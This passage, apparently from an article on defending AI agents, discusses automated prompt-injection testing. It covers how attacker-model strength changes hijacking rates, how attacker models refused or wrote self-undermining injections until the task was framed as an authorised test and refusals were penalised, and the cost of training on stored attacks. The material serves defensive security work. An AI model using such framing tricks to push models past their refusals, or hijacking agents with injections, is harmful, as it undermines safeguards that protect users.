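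The quality of such a test depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks. The many-task injections hijacked Qwen3-4B 45.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them, but only 10.7% of the time when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. A developer who used the weaker attacker to save money could underestimate its agent's hijacking rate by a factor of about four.

General-purpose models may also refuse to help. At first, 37% of the failed searches with GPT-5-mini ended with no injection. Sometimes the attacker model wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Presenting the work as an authorised security test and penalising refusals reduced the share with no injection to 2%, although explicit refusals rose from 10% to 21%. OpenAI doesn't have this problem with a model it trained specifically to attack. Small developers would benefit if large companies gave verified security testers models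 that refuse less.

A small developer can skip the search for attacks by training on published ones. At $5 an hour, training Chen and colleagues' Qwen model on injections they had already found cost about $280. But stored attacks aren't updated as the model changes, which made the defence much weaker in the MixAT experiments. Cheaper search would let more small developers generate new attacks throughout training, as OpenAI can already afford to do.
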